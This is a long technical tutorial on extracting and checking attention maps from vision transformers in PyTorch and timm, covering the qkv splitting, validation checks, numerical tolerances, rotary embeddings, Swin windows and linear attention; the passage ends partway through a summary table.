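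Custom models can drop attention weights even in evaluation mode if they pass a constant nonzero dropout probability to *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*. According to PyTorch's documentation, the function always applies the probability it receives, so the calling code has to pass zero outside training.

The `detach` call drops the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. PyTorch keeps no such record inside `torch.no_grad()`, so the call is only a precaution there. In a pass that needs gradients, saving a tensor without `detach` would keep the record in memory for as long as the dictionary exists.

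Even without `detach`, the rebuilt matrix can't be used for gradient-based maps. PyTorch cannot differentiate the class score with respect to it, because the score depends on the kernel's output and not on a matrix computed later. The gradient with respect to a head's attention matrix A can still be computed by hand as GVᵀ, where G is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output AV. The input to the output projection holds the head outputs side by side, so G is the head's slice of the gradient with respect to that input.

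### Memory, and moving tensors off the GPU

The memory needed for the saved queries, keys and values grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N, while the memory for the attention matrices grows with N². If each head's query, key and value vectors have 64 entries, saving them takes 192/N times as much memory as saving the matrices. For DeiT-Tiny at 224 pixels, the vectors take about 0.45 MB per layer and the matrices about 0.47 MB. For the ViT-L/16 with 4,101 tokens, the vectors take 1.2 GB across all 24 layers, while the matrices would take 25.8 GB.

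The captured projections may still take up too much GPU memory during a long run. Writing `output.detach().cpu()` in the hook copies each layer's projection to ordinary memory as soon as the layer has run. The copy makes the program wait for the GPU, so it is best to save only the layers of interest.

A map that uses only the CLS row requires only the CLS query and all the keys, because softmax normalizes each row separately.

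### From 576 columns to three heads

The captured tensor has shape (1, 197, 576), for one image, 197 tokens and 576 columns. Columns 0 to 191 hold the queries, 192 to 383 the keys, and 384 to 575 the values. Within each group, the first 64 columns belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1 and the last 64 to head 2. The keys of head 1 are therefore in columns 256 to 319.

```python
def rebuild(attn, qkv):
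    B, N, _ = qkv.shape
    q, k, v = (qkv.reshape(B, N, 3, attn.num_heads, attn.head_dim)
                  .permute(2, 0, 3, 1, 4)
                  .unbind(0))
    scores = (q * attn.scale) @ k.transpose(-2, -1)
    return scores.softmax(dim=-1), v

weights, v = rebuild(attn, captured["qkv"])
cls_to_patches = weights[0, :, 0, 1:]        # (3, 196)
```

| Step | Shape | Meaning of the axes |
|---|---|---|
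| Output of `qkv` | (1, 197, 576) | image, token, column |
| `reshape` | (1, 197, 3, 3, 64) | image, token, projection, head, entry |
| `permute(2, 0, 3, 1, 4)` | (3, 1, 3, 197, 64) | projection, image, head, token, entry |
| `unbind(0)` | three of (1, 3, 197, 64) | image, head, token, entry |
| Scores and weights | (1, 3, 197, 197) | image, head, query token, key token |

The scale is 1/√64 = 0.125. Since 0.125 is a power of two, multiplying by it causes no rounding at ordinary magnitudes, so it makes no difference whether the code scales the queries or the scores. The projection output already includes the layer's bias.

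Both `reshape` and `permute` are necessary. A direct `qkv.reshape(3, 1, 3, 197, 64)` runs without error because the number of entries is the same, but it fills the new shape in memory order, so it mixes entries from different tokens.

### An axis swap that raises no error

After the reshape, the DeiT-Tiny tensor has two adjacent axes of size 3, one for the projection and one for the head. Swapping them in the permutation, as in `permute(3, 0, 2, 1, 4)`, gives three tensors with the expected shape but the wrong contents. `q` holds the query, key and value of head 0, and `k` holds those of head 1.

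| Slice of the result | Correct split | Swapped split |
|---|---|---|
| "Head 0" | queries of head 0 with keys of head 0 | queries of head 0 with queries of head 1 |
| "Head 1" | queries of head 1 with keys of head 1 | keys of head 0 with keys of head 1 |
| "Head 2" | queries of head 2 with keys of head 2 | values of head 0 with values of head 1 |

The code then scales these products, applies the softmax and returns a (1, 3, 197, 197) tensor whose rows sum to 1, but none of the three slices is an attention matrix of the model. On ViT-B/16, the same line would raise an error, because unbinding an axis of size 12 gives twelve tensors and the code expects three. A small model is convenient for developing extraction code, but testing only on this one would miss the mistake.

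A related mistake is to reshape to `(B, N, num_heads, 3, head_dim)` and then move the fourth axis to the front. This produces correct shapes for any number of heads, but it assumes that each head's query, key and value sit next to one another in memory, which is false for timm's ViT. Other libraries arrange their columns differently. In NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.nn.module.attention_layers*, the head axis comes first, and the query, key and value entries alternate within each head. The right split depends on the model's code, so the safest approach is to copy the reshape from there.

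Some implementations use separate linear layers for the queries, keys and values, so these don't have to be split out of a combined output. Each layer needs its own hook, and its output only has to be split into heads.

### Starting from saved hidden states

When only the token states from a forward pass have been saved, they are enough to rebuild the attention matrix if the model's weights are also available. The attention layer works on a normalised version of the residual stream, so the code has to apply the layer's normalisation to the saved states before projecting them to queries and keys.

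```python
block = model.blocks[11]
with torch.no_grad():
    qkv = block.attn.qkv(block.norm1(z))     # z: states entering layer 11
    weights, v = rebuild(block.attn, qkv)
```

Rebuilding the matrix requires the layer's own normalisation module, which has a learned gain and bias for each of the 192 entries. Standardising the vectors by hand therefore gives different queries and keys. Neither this mistake nor omitting the normalisation raises an error.

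A layer computes its attention from the states that enter it. In a 12-layer model with layers counted from 0, rebuilding the matrix for the last layer, layer 11, therefore requires the output of layer 10. Hugging Face returns 13 hidden states for such a model, starting with the embedded patches at index 0, so the input to layer 11 is at index 11. timm's `forward_intermediates` returns the output of each layer, so the same input is at index 10.

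By default, the timm function also leaves out the CLS token. The CLS row is then missing, and every other row is wrong because the softmax denominator omits the CLS key. Passing `return_prefix_tokens=True` returns the missing token, which then has to go back in front of the patches. The `norm` option should stay off because it applies the model's final normalisation to the states.

PyTorch's built-in `MultiheadAttention`, which torchvision uses, keeps the joint projection as a bare parameter, `in_proj_weight`, so there is no projection module to hook. A hook on the attention layer can instead save the layer's input, which torchvision has already normalised. Multiplying this input by `in_proj_weight` and adding `in_proj_bias` then gives the same kind of joint tensor as timm's `qkv`.

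### Hooks and replaced forward functions

A replaced `forward` function misses later changes to the library. A typical replacement computes the projection, the scaled scores, the softmax, the weighted average and the output projection. timm's current attention layer can also optionally normalise the queries and keys after the split, add a mask to the scores, and normalise the merged head outputs before the output projection, and a typical replacement leaves these steps out.

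The old replacement still gives the right answer in a plain ViT, where the extra steps do nothing, but it skips those steps in a model that uses them. Skipping a normalisation raises no error, because normalising a tensor does not change its shape.

Other changes cause an immediate failure. An old replacement function that accepts only the token states raises an error when the surrounding block also passes a mask. Adding `**kwargs` to the function's signature is a common fix, but the function then ignores the mask. Old replacements also assume that the head width equals the token width divided by the number of heads, but timm now allows other widths.

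A model may also compute attention in a new way. timm added differential attention in December 2025, according to the release notes in *PyTorch Image Models*. In that design, a layer subtracts one attention matrix from another, so a replacement that uses a single softmax gives a different result.

Later layers receive the replacement's output, so a faulty replacement changes the model's results, and comparing the class scores before and after the replacement will often reveal the fault. A hook doesn't change the model, so the class scores stay the same even if the rebuilt matrix is wrong, and comparing them can't reveal the error.

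Code that rebuilds the matrix can also go out of date because it duplicates part of the library. The GitHub user zlapp shared a hook recipe that projects the attention layer's input a second time and computes the attention weights from the result. The recipe has no query-key normalisation, yet its main script loops over every timm model whose name begins with "vit". For a model with that normalisation, the recipe would produce the wrong attention map but would not change the model's prediction.

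Hooking a later point in the layer reduces the problem. The tutorial *Capture Activations and Attention Maps using PyTorch Hooks* attaches hooks to timm's `q_norm` and `k_norm` modules. In a plain ViT, these modules pass their input through unchanged, but hooks on them still fire. The hooks receive queries and keys that timm has already split into heads, which also rules out the axis swap. The captured queries and keys would still lack the rotary position embeddings that some newer models apply after this point.

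### Four checks, in order

The checks below start with the one that takes the least compute and end with the strictest. The code runs the model on the image twice, once with fused attention in every layer and once with eager attention in the layer under test.

```python
from torch.testing import assert_close

saved = {}
def keep(name):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        saved[name] = output.detach().clone()
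    return hook

handles = [attn.qkv.register_forward_hook(keep("qkv")),
           attn.register_forward_hook(keep("output")),
           attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(keep("eager"))]
with torch.no_grad():
    model(x)
    fused = dict(saved)
    attn.fused_attn = False
    model(x)
    attn.fused_attn = True
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()

    weights, v = rebuild(attn, fused["qkv"])
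    merged = (weights @ v).transpose(1, 2).reshape(1, 197, 192)
    output = attn.proj(merged)

sums = weights.sum(dim=-1)
assert weights.shape == (1, 3, 197, 197)
assert_close(sums, torch.ones_like(sums))
assert_close(weights, saved["eager"], rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-7)
assert_close(output, fused["output"], rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-4)
```

Checking the tensor's shape can reveal that it is the wrong kind of tensor. In the pull request *Notebook for attention map over input image*, a user of DINOv2, a family of self-supervised ViTs, expected a tensor of shape (1, 12, 4629, 4629) and got (1, 4629, 768). The tensor contained the layer's output instead of its attention weights because of xFormers, a library of fused kernels.

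Checking that each row sums to 1 catches raw scores that were never put through a softmax. It also catches a softmax over the wrong axis, which makes the columns sum to 1 instead of the rows. A correct sum shows only that the code normalised the scores, since the rows would sum to 1 even if the scores were wrong.

The rebuilt matrix can be compared with the weights the library itself returns under eager attention. Switching only the tested layer to eager attention prevents small rounding differences in earlier layers from reaching its input and adding to the discrepancy.

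The last check multiplies the rebuilt weights by the values, merges the heads and applies the output projection. The result should match the layer's output with the fused kernel. Unlike the eager comparison, this check also tests the values, and it works for models that have no eager code.

A match here does not determine the weights uniquely, because each row of A has 197 weights and the head's output for that token has only 64 numbers. A coding mistake is very unlikely to produce wrong weights that give the same output, but the comparison with eager weights is still worth running where the library allows it.

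The first two checks can miss a missing scale factor. In the three-token example, omitting the scale changes the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, but both checks still pass because there are still three weights and they sum to 1. The eager comparison fails, with a difference of 0.202 on the first weight. The output check also fails, because the head's output changes from (0.311, 0.090) to (0.204, 0.016).

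The mistake would not be obvious from the picture, since the three tokens keep their order and only the contrast changes. In DeiT-Tiny, the contrast changes far more. Omitting the scale of 0.125 makes every score eight times too large, which raises the ratio between any two weights to the eighth power. A token with twice the weight of another would appear to have 256 times the weight. The order within one head stays the same, but averaging several heads can change the order of the patches.

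Both published recipes above avoid this mistake. zlapp multiplies the scores by the layer's scale, and *Capture Activations and Attention Maps using PyTorch Hooks* applies it to the queries as it saves them. Someone who combines parts of the two could easily apply the scale twice or not at all.

| Mistake in DeiT-Tiny | Shape | Row sums | Eager weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the layer's output instead of its weights | fails | – | – | – |
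| Softmax over the wrong axis | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Scale omitted | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Projection and head axes swapped | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Normalisation omitted with saved hidden states | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Correct queries and keys, wrong values | passes | passes | passes | fails |

### How closely the numbers should agree

Two correct computations of the same values rarely agree to the last digit, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. For this reason, PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations. Results can differ between CPU and GPU, and between a slice of a full computation and the same computation run on the slice alone. A CLS row computed by itself may therefore differ slightly from the first row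 of the full matrix.

The comparison function in the code accepts a value if it differs from the expected value by at most atol + rtol × |expected|. PyTorch's *torch.testing* gives the default tolerances for each number format. The third column below shows the largest relative error from rounding a single number.

| Format | Fraction bits | Rounding error | Default rtol | Default atol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
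| float32 | 23 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0039 | 0.016 | 0.00001 |

The default float32 tolerances are not well suited to attention weights. No weight exceeds 1, so the absolute tolerance of 0.00001 accounts for nearly all of the allowed difference. That is a reasonable 0.2% of the average weight with 197 tokens, but about 4% with 4,101 tokens, which is enough to hide a small systematic error. The code above therefore uses a much smaller absolute tolerance and a larger relative one.

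A tolerance can also be too strict. The forum thread *Scaled_dot_product_attention is not numerically stable* describes a test that compared a custom transformer with timm's at a relative tolerance of 1e-7. The test began to fail when timm switched to fused attention. Neighbouring float32 numbers can have a relative difference slightly above 1e-7, so the test required agreement almost to the last bit. The thread considers 1e-6 instead.

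Large discrepancies usually have a cause other than rounding. In the thread *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a user found differences of up to 0.43 between compiled and eager attention, with all 25,600 elements mismatched. Another participant reproduced the result and got only ordinary rounding differences after disabling dropout.

On recent Nvidia GPUs, a float32 comparison may also fail by a moderate amount because of TF32, a mode that uses only the first 10 fraction bits of each input to a matrix product. PyTorch leaves it off for matrix products by default, but training scripts often turn it on for speed. Setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision = "ieee"` restores full precision.

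*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) says that bfloat16 has the range of float32 but much less precision, since it keeps only 7 fraction bits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can move a score by up to 0.031. Because the softmax exponentiates the score, an absolute error in the score becomes a relative error of about the same size in the weight. A single rounding can thus change a weight by 3%, roughly twice the default relative tolerance. Two correct implementations can therefore fail the test if only one of them rounds its scores.

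timm's eager code stores the scores of a bfloat16 model in bfloat16. By contrast, PyTorch's unfused "math" backend converts bfloat16 inputs to float32, computes the attention there and rounds only the final result. Rebuilding the matrix with `q.float()` and `k.float()` also does the computation in float32, so the result is more accurate than the eager weights it might be compared with. Row sums also need a looser tolerance if the code stores the weights in bfloat16, because each weight can be off by 0.4%. A tolerance of 0.01 is suitable in that case, compared with 0.00001 in float32.

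The fused kernel is also an imperfect reference. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) wrote a version of FlashAttention with adjustable precision and compared it with ordinary attention on random queries, keys and values. They used ordinary attention in float64 as the reference. In bfloat16, FlashAttention's largest error was roughly ten times that of ordinary attention. The gap between the two methods grew with sequence length, because longer sequences require more blocks and more rescaling of the running totals. A bfloat16 tolerance that works for 197 tokens may therefore be too tight for 4,101.

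A low-precision test is fairest when every method gets the same rounded inputs. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) computes its reference values in float64 from the stored bfloat16 tensors, then rounds saved outputs to bfloat16 to match the kernel's format. The equivalent for a ViT is to convert the captured queries, keys and values with `.double()`, compute AV and round the result. This result is best compared with the input to `attn.proj`, because the output projection adds its own rounding. Both tensors must be on the same device and have the same dtype, since `assert_close` checks these by default.

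Single entries of the output can still fail a relative test, because positive and negative terms may nearly cancel and leave a small number with a large relative error. Dividing the norm of the whole difference by the norm of the reference output avoids this. In bfloat16 this ratio should usually stay below about 0.01, whereas omitting the scale in the three-token example gives 0.40. Mistakes in the scale, the axes or the choice of layer do not depend on the number format, so it is easiest to run all four checks on one image in float32 and then switch back to bfloat16 for the rest of the dataset.

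## Models that depart from the plain attention formula

The `rebuild` function from the previous section computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d) straight from the projection output. That is correct for DeiT-Tiny and ViT-B/16, but many newer vision transformers change the queries, the keys or the scores before the softmax. One formula covers most of these changes:

A = softmax(s · R(N(Q)) R(N(K))ᵀ + B + M)

N normalises each query and key, R rotates them according to their position in the image, s is the scale, B is a position bias and M is a mask. In a plain ViT, N and R do nothing, s is 1/√d, and B and M are zero. Comparing the result with the weights from eager attention or with the layer's output reveals a missing step.

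### Normalised queries and keys

Query-key normalisation usually divides each query and key vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain. With a gain of 1, every query and key has length √d, where d is the head width. The score then depends only on the angle θ between the query and the key and equals √d · cos θ, which lies between −8 and 8 when d is 64.

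Skipping the normalisation makes the scores depend on the original query and key lengths. The query's length multiplies every score in its row, which changes the contrast between the weights but not their order. Key lengths differ from token to token, so they can also change the order. Suppose a query has length 8, and two keys have lengths 4 and 10 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with the query. The normalised scores are 7.2 and 4.8, which gives the first key 11 times the weight of the second. Without normalisation, the scores are 3.6 and 6.0, and the second key gets 11 times the weight of the first.

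Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.attn*, written for a video-generating model, normalises queries and keys this way and then rotates them. It can also multiply each head's output by a learned gate. When the gate is on, the output check fails even with correct weights unless the rebuilding code also applies the gate. In timm's attention layers, it is safest to call `q_norm` and `k_norm` every time, since the calls are harmless in models that don't normalise.

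### Rotary position embeddings

In a plain ViT, the queries and keys already reflect the position vectors when they leave the projection. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) are instead applied to the queries and keys in every layer, after the projection. *What DINO saw* (2026) notes that Meta's self-supervised DINO models switched from learned position vectors in DINO and DINOv2 to RoPE in DINOv3. Extraction code written for DINOv2 can therefore run on DINOv3 but give wrong maps, because it skips the rotation.

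RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position a and a key at position b,

(R_a q) · (R_b k) = q · (R_{b−a} k)

so the score between two patches depends on their content and on the offset between them. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, give each patch coordinates in a box from −1 to 1. They describe the result as a bias that depends on relative position, but the released code rotates the vectors and adds nothing to the scores. Each angle is 2π × coordinate / period. A head of width 64 has 16 periods, from 1 to about 75, and uses each of them once for the vertical axis and once for the horizontal axis. *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025) extends the same rule to three axes.

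A head of width 4 is small enough to work through by hand. It has one period, equal to 1, and the second and fourth entries of each query and key form the horizontal pair. On a 14×14 grid, each column step turns that pair by 360°/7 = 51.4°. In this example, three patches in the same row, in columns 3, 4 and 6 (counting from 0), have keys (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0). The patch in column 3 has the query (0, 2, 0, 0).

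1. The centre of column 3 has the coordinate −0.5, which means a rotation of −180°. The query becomes (0, −2, 0, 0) and the key in that column becomes (0, −1, 0, 0). Their dot product is still 2.
2. Column 4 has an angle of −128.6°, so its key becomes (0, −1.247, 0, −1.564). The dot product falls from 4 to 2.494.
3. Column 6 has an angle of −25.7°, so its key becomes (0, 2.703, 0, −1.302). The dot product changes from 6 to −5.406.

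Dividing by √4 and applying the softmax gives the weights below. The last column shows the result if the CLS token has the same query vector.

| Key | Weight without rotation | Actual weight, query in column 3 | Actual weight, CLS query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 3 | 0.090 | 0.434 | 0.024 |
| Column 4 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.018 |
| Column 6 | 0.665 | 0.011 | 0.958 |

A map rebuilt from the unrotated vectors would give two thirds of the patch's attention to column 6, which really receives about 1%.

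The CLS column differs because DINOv3 rotates the patch tokens but not the CLS or register tokens. A CLS map therefore still needs the rotation applied to the patch keys, even though CLS has no position. Moving the origin would change the scores between the unrotated CLS query and the rotated patch keys. *Active Vision Transformers* (2026) reasons that the choice of origin does not affect attention under RoPE, which is true of the scores between patches but not of these.

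Libraries also pair the entries differently. timm's *DINOv3 rotary position embedding impl* supports an interleaved layout, which pairs neighbouring entries, and a half layout, which pairs each entry with the one half a vector away. DINOv3 uses the half layout. Under the interleaved layout, the second entry in the example would pair with the first and rotate with the vertical position. All three patches are in one row, so the patch query would get the same wrong weights as with no rotation.

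Some models have different rotary angles in each layer. The "mixed" models in timm, which come from *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024), learn separate frequencies for every layer and head, so the angles from layer 3 are wrong for layer 4.

### Extracting attention from DINOv3

In Transformers, eager attention returns weights that already include the rotation.

```python
import torch
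from transformers import AutoImageProcessor, AutoModel

name = "facebook/dinov3-vits16-pretrain-lvd1689m"
processor = AutoImageProcessor.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager").eval()

inputs = processor(images=image, return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

prefix = 1 + model.config.num_register_tokens      # CLS and registers
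attention = outputs.attentions[-1]                 # (1, 6, 201, 201)
cls_to_patches = attention[0, :, 0, prefix:]       # (6, 196)
```

*DINOv3* orders its tokens as CLS, registers, patches. A 224-pixel image has 1 + 4 + 196 = 201 tokens. A comment in the example in Hugging Face's *DINOv3* documentation gives 256 patches, but that is the number for a 256-pixel image.

The number of registers should come from the model's configuration. Meta's released models have four, while the configuration class defaults to zero. *Growing to See* (2026) followed the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet, and that recipe disables registers.

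The custom attention function that keeps only the CLS row for large images works on DINOv3 without changes, because Transformers rotates the queries and keys before it calls the function. In timm, turning off fused attention and hooking `attn_drop` also gives the correct weights. Rebuilding the weights from a fused pass requires one more hook to save the rotation angles that the model passes to the layer.

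```python
import timm, torch
from timm.layers import apply_rot_embed_cat

model = timm.create_model("vit_small_patch16_dinov3", pretrained=True).eval()
attn = model.blocks[-1].attn
saved = {}

def save_qkv(module, args, output):
    saved["qkv"] = output.detach()

def save_rope(module, args, kwargs):
    saved["rope"] = kwargs["rope"]

handles = [attn.qkv.register_forward_hook(save_qkv),
           attn.register_forward_pre_hook(save_rope, with_kwargs=True)]
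with torch.no_grad():
    model(x)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

B, N, _ = saved["qkv"].shape
q, k, v = (saved["qkv"].reshape(B, N, 3, attn.num_heads, attn.head_dim)
                       .permute(2, 0, 3, 1, 4).unbind(0))
q, k = attn.q_norm(q), attn.k_norm(k)
n = attn.num_prefix_tokens                         # 5

def rotate(t):
    patches = apply_rot_embed_cat(t[:, :, n:], saved["rope"],
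                                  half=attn.rotate_half)
    return torch.cat([t[:, :, :n], patches], dim=2)

weights = (rotate(q) * attn.scale @ rotate(k).transpose(-2, -1)).softmax(-1)
```

timm also has versions whose names end in `_dinov3_qkvb`, which include a bias on the projection. *EVA*, the timm source file that defines both, shows that these versions pass `qkv.weight` to a function and never call the `qkv` module, so the hook doesn't fire. The version without the bias is therefore easier to use, and comments in the file describe the extra bias as zero.

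Hugging Face's settings for DINOv3 give the queries and values a bias but not the keys. In a plain ViT, a key bias would make no difference, since it adds the same amount to every score in a row and the softmax cancels it. With RoPE it would matter, because the bias would be rotated by a different angle at each patch. Code that projects saved token states by hand must therefore leave out the key bias, which takes particular care when the bias vector is joint. *burn_dinov3 0.1.2*, a Rust port, uses a joint projection with a mask on its bias. EVA-02, another rotary model, also has a zero key bias in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.vit_eva02*.

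Training mode changes the attention weights even without dropout. Siméoni and colleagues rescale the coordinate box by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 during training to make the model robust to different resolutions. Hugging Face's implementation does this by default in training mode, so two passes over the same image can give different maps.

Low precision can also make attention maps differ. In September 2026, timm began keeping fixed rotary frequencies and coordinates in at least float32, even in half-precision models. According to *PyTorch Image Models*, this can change low-precision outputs. The notes list the change between releases 1.0.30 and 1.0.31, so a bfloat16 map is reproducible only if its maker records the timm version. Maps can also differ slightly from those of Meta's original code, which stores the rotary periods in bfloat16. That rounding alone can move an angle by up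 to about one degree.

### Position bias

Swin, a family of transformers that restricts attention to small windows, encodes position by adding a bias, B, to the attention scores. *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the original formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V. The entries of B come from a table learned for each head and indexed by the vertical and horizontal offset between the two tokens. A 7×7 window has 13×13 = 169 possible offsets. Raising one entry of B by 1 multiplies that token's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others in the row, so a map computed without B can miss a strong preference for nearby tokens.

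BEiT, a self-supervised ViT, does the same over the whole image. For a 14×14 grid, its table has 27×27 = 729 offsets and three more entries that involve the CLS token. The same entry applies whenever CLS attends to any patch, so omitting B leaves the ratios between patches in the CLS row correct and changes only their total. Omitting B does make the ratios in the patch rows wrong. It also makes an average of CLS rows over heads wrong, because each head's total changes by a different factor.

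OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.utils.attention* implements both models. With the default bias setting, its BEiT layer never calls the `qkv` module, so a hook there captures nothing, as with timm's `_qkvb` models.

Each attention head in ConViT has a learned gate, g, that controls the balance between content and position, as *Translution* (2025) describes. The attention weights are (1 − g) times a softmax over content scores plus g times a softmax over position scores, so rebuilding them from queries and keys alone recovers only the content part.

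The bias also limits how far one can enlarge the input to get a finer map. Liu and colleagues trained a small Swin model on 256-pixel images with 8×8 windows, then ran it on 768-pixel images with 24×24 windows by interpolating the bias table. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.7% to 68.7%, so the finer map would come from a much worse classifier. Fine-tuning at the new size raised accuracy to 83.2%.

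### Cosine attention

Swin V2 replaces the dot-product score with cos(q, k)/τ + B, where τ is a temperature learned separately for each head in each layer. Liu and colleagues made this change because, in large models, a few pairs of pixels often dominated the attention of some heads. The cosine ignores vector length, so long vectors can no longer produce extreme scores.

The temperature τ replaces √d, and dividing the cosines by √d instead flattens the map. In OpenMMLab's code, 1/τ starts at 10 and cannot exceed 100. If two keys have cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with the query, the first gets 20 times the weight of the second at 1/τ = 10. With the usual factor of 1/√d and Swin's head width of 32, it gets only 5% more.

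In the paper, a small network computes the bias B from the offset between two tokens. The code then applies a sigmoid to the network's output and multiplies by 16, which keeps B between 0 and 16. A rebuild that follows only the paper's equation would omit these two steps.

### Masks for images of varying size

NaFlexViT, a timm model, accepts images of different sizes and shapes in one batch. It pads the shorter sequences to a common length and masks the padding by setting M to 0 for real tokens and −∞ for padded ones. If an image has 196 patches in a sequence of 256 and all scores are equal, recomputing the attention without the mask puts 23% of it on padding. The ratios between real patches within a row stay correct, but the share on padding varies between heads, which distorts their average.

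Masking only the keys leaves the rows of padded queries in place. These rows look normal but don't correspond to anything in the image, so code that averages over queries should drop them.

Libraries also differ in how they use true-or-false masks. In Flax, a library for the JAX framework, False marks a token to ignore, but in the padding mask of PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention`, True does. Some code multiplies the weights by a mask after the softmax, so correctly extracted rows may not sum to 1.

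### Placing shifted windows back on the image

Swin-T, the "Tiny" Swin model, starts with a 56×56 grid of tokens for a 224-pixel image and divides it into 64 windows of 7×7. Each head has 64 attention matrices of 49×49, where a plain ViT would have one of 3,136×3,136 for the same grid. Every second layer shifts the windows by three tokens so information can cross their borders.

The code implements the shift by rolling the grid up and to the left, so tokens that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Consider a 4×4 grid with tokens numbered 0 to 15 row by row, 2×2 windows and a shift of one. After the roll, the first window holds the four central tokens (5, 6, 9 and 10), and the last holds the four corners of the image (15, 12, 3 and 0). A mask adds −100 to the scores between tokens that are not neighbours in the image, so each corner attends only to itself. Without the mask, a rebuilt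 map would show opposite corners attending to each other.

Applying the same roll and split to the token numbers shows where each weight belongs.

```python
def windows_to_grid(weights, H, W, M, shift):
    # weights: (windows, heads, M*M, M*M) for one image
    index = torch.arange(H * W, device=weights.device).view(H, W)
    index = index.roll((-shift, -shift), dims=(0, 1))
    index = (index.view(H // M, M, W // M, M)
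                  .permute(0, 2, 1, 3).reshape(-1, M * M))
    full = weights.new_zeros(weights.shape[1], H * W, H * W)
    for i, w in zip(index, weights):
        full[:, i[:, None], i[None, :]] = w
    return full                                    # (heads, H*W, H*W)
```

Row i of the result, reshaped to H×W, shows where token i attends. It is zero outside the token's window because the layer never computed those weights. In Swin-T's first stage, the full matrices take 118 MB per layer, compared with 1.8 MB for the windows. For large images, it is therefore better to build only the rows of interest.

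The `shift` argument must match the shift the layer used. OpenMMLab's code sets it to zero by default when the grid is no larger than one window, as in the last stage of Swin-T. If the grid does not divide evenly into windows, the code pads it on the right and at the bottom. It does not mask this padding, so real tokens can attend to it, and their attention rows sum to less than 1 once the padding is cropped.

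### Reduced keys and pooling heads

The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) shortens the list of keys and values. In its early stages, a learned layer merges blocks of neighbouring tokens before the key and value projections. With a 56×56 grid and a reduction of 8 per side, 3,136 queries attend to 49 keys:

A = softmax(Q K_rᵀ/√d), with shape 3,136 × 49

Each column of A covers a block of 8×8 tokens, or 32×32 pixels, so each row can be reshaped into a 7×7 map. Computing the keys by hand from the layer's full input would skip the merging and give a 3,136×3,136 matrix that the model never used. A hook on the key-value projection captures the keys and values computed from the merged tokens.

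Some models have no CLS token, and row 0 of the attention matrix then belongs to the top-left patch. Code written for ViT-B/16 will plot that row without complaint. SigLIP, which matches images with text, instead ends in an attention pooling head, where a learned query attends to all the final tokens:

a = softmax(q_pool Kᵀ/√d), with one row per head

In a model with an attention-pooling head, the pooling query's attention row is the counterpart of the CLS row in the last layer. The query is the same for every image, so differences between two images' maps come entirely from the keys. In timm, the setting `global_pool="map"` indicates this kind of head, and hooks on its query and key-value projections are enough to rebuild the row.

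A model can also have a CLS token but not use it for its output. timm's DINOv3 models average the patch tokens by default, so the CLS row of the last layer has no effect on the output. They use the CLS state as the output only with `global_pool="token"`.

### Differential attention and linear attention

Differential attention computes two sets of queries and keys and subtracts one softmax from the other. With the usual scaling, the formula in DantinoX's *Core Layers*, the documentation of a transformer library, becomes

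A = softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)

where λ is learned. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the two softmax rows are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The result is (0.565, 0.095, −0.160). The layer subtracts part of the third token's value, while a map made from the first softmax alone would show that token with a small positive weight. Rows sum to 1 − λ, so a correct matrix fails the usual row-sum check. A colour scale that starts at zero would hide the negative weights.

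Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) for timm links to two small trained ViTs of this kind. A hook placed directly after the softmax captures the weights before the subtraction, so the extraction code has to do the subtraction. DantinoX also normalises and rescales the result after multiplying by the values, so an output check has to include both steps.

Linear attention has no softmax matrix to recover. It replaces the exponential of the dot product with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that makes the entries positive or zero. The output for token i is then

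φ(q_i)ᵀ S / (φ(q_i)ᵀ z), with S = Σ_j φ(k_j) v_jᵀ and z = Σ_j φ(k_j)

The layer computes S and z once and reuses them for every query. For heads of width 64, S has 4,096 entries regardless of image size, and the layer never computes a weight for each pair of tokens. Unlike a fused kernel, it doesn't apply a softmax.

One can still calculate the formula's implied weights as φ(q_i)·φ(k_j) / φ(q_i)ᵀz. In the three-token example from the start, with φ adding 1 to each non-negative entry, they are 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. Softmax would give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a sharper map that does not represent what the layer computed. MIT's EfficientViT uses linear attention, so the softmax recipe does not apply to it.

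Channel attention, as in XCiT, uses a softmax matrix that compares feature channels across the whole image. The matrix's rows and columns do not correspond to patches, so it cannot be reshaped into an attention map.

### What to look for in the code

A few minutes with the attention layer's `forward` method will usually show which of these steps a model includes.

| In the code | Meaning | What to do |
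|---|---|---|
| `q_norm`, `k_norm`, `rms_norm` | Normalised queries and keys | Normalise before computing scores |
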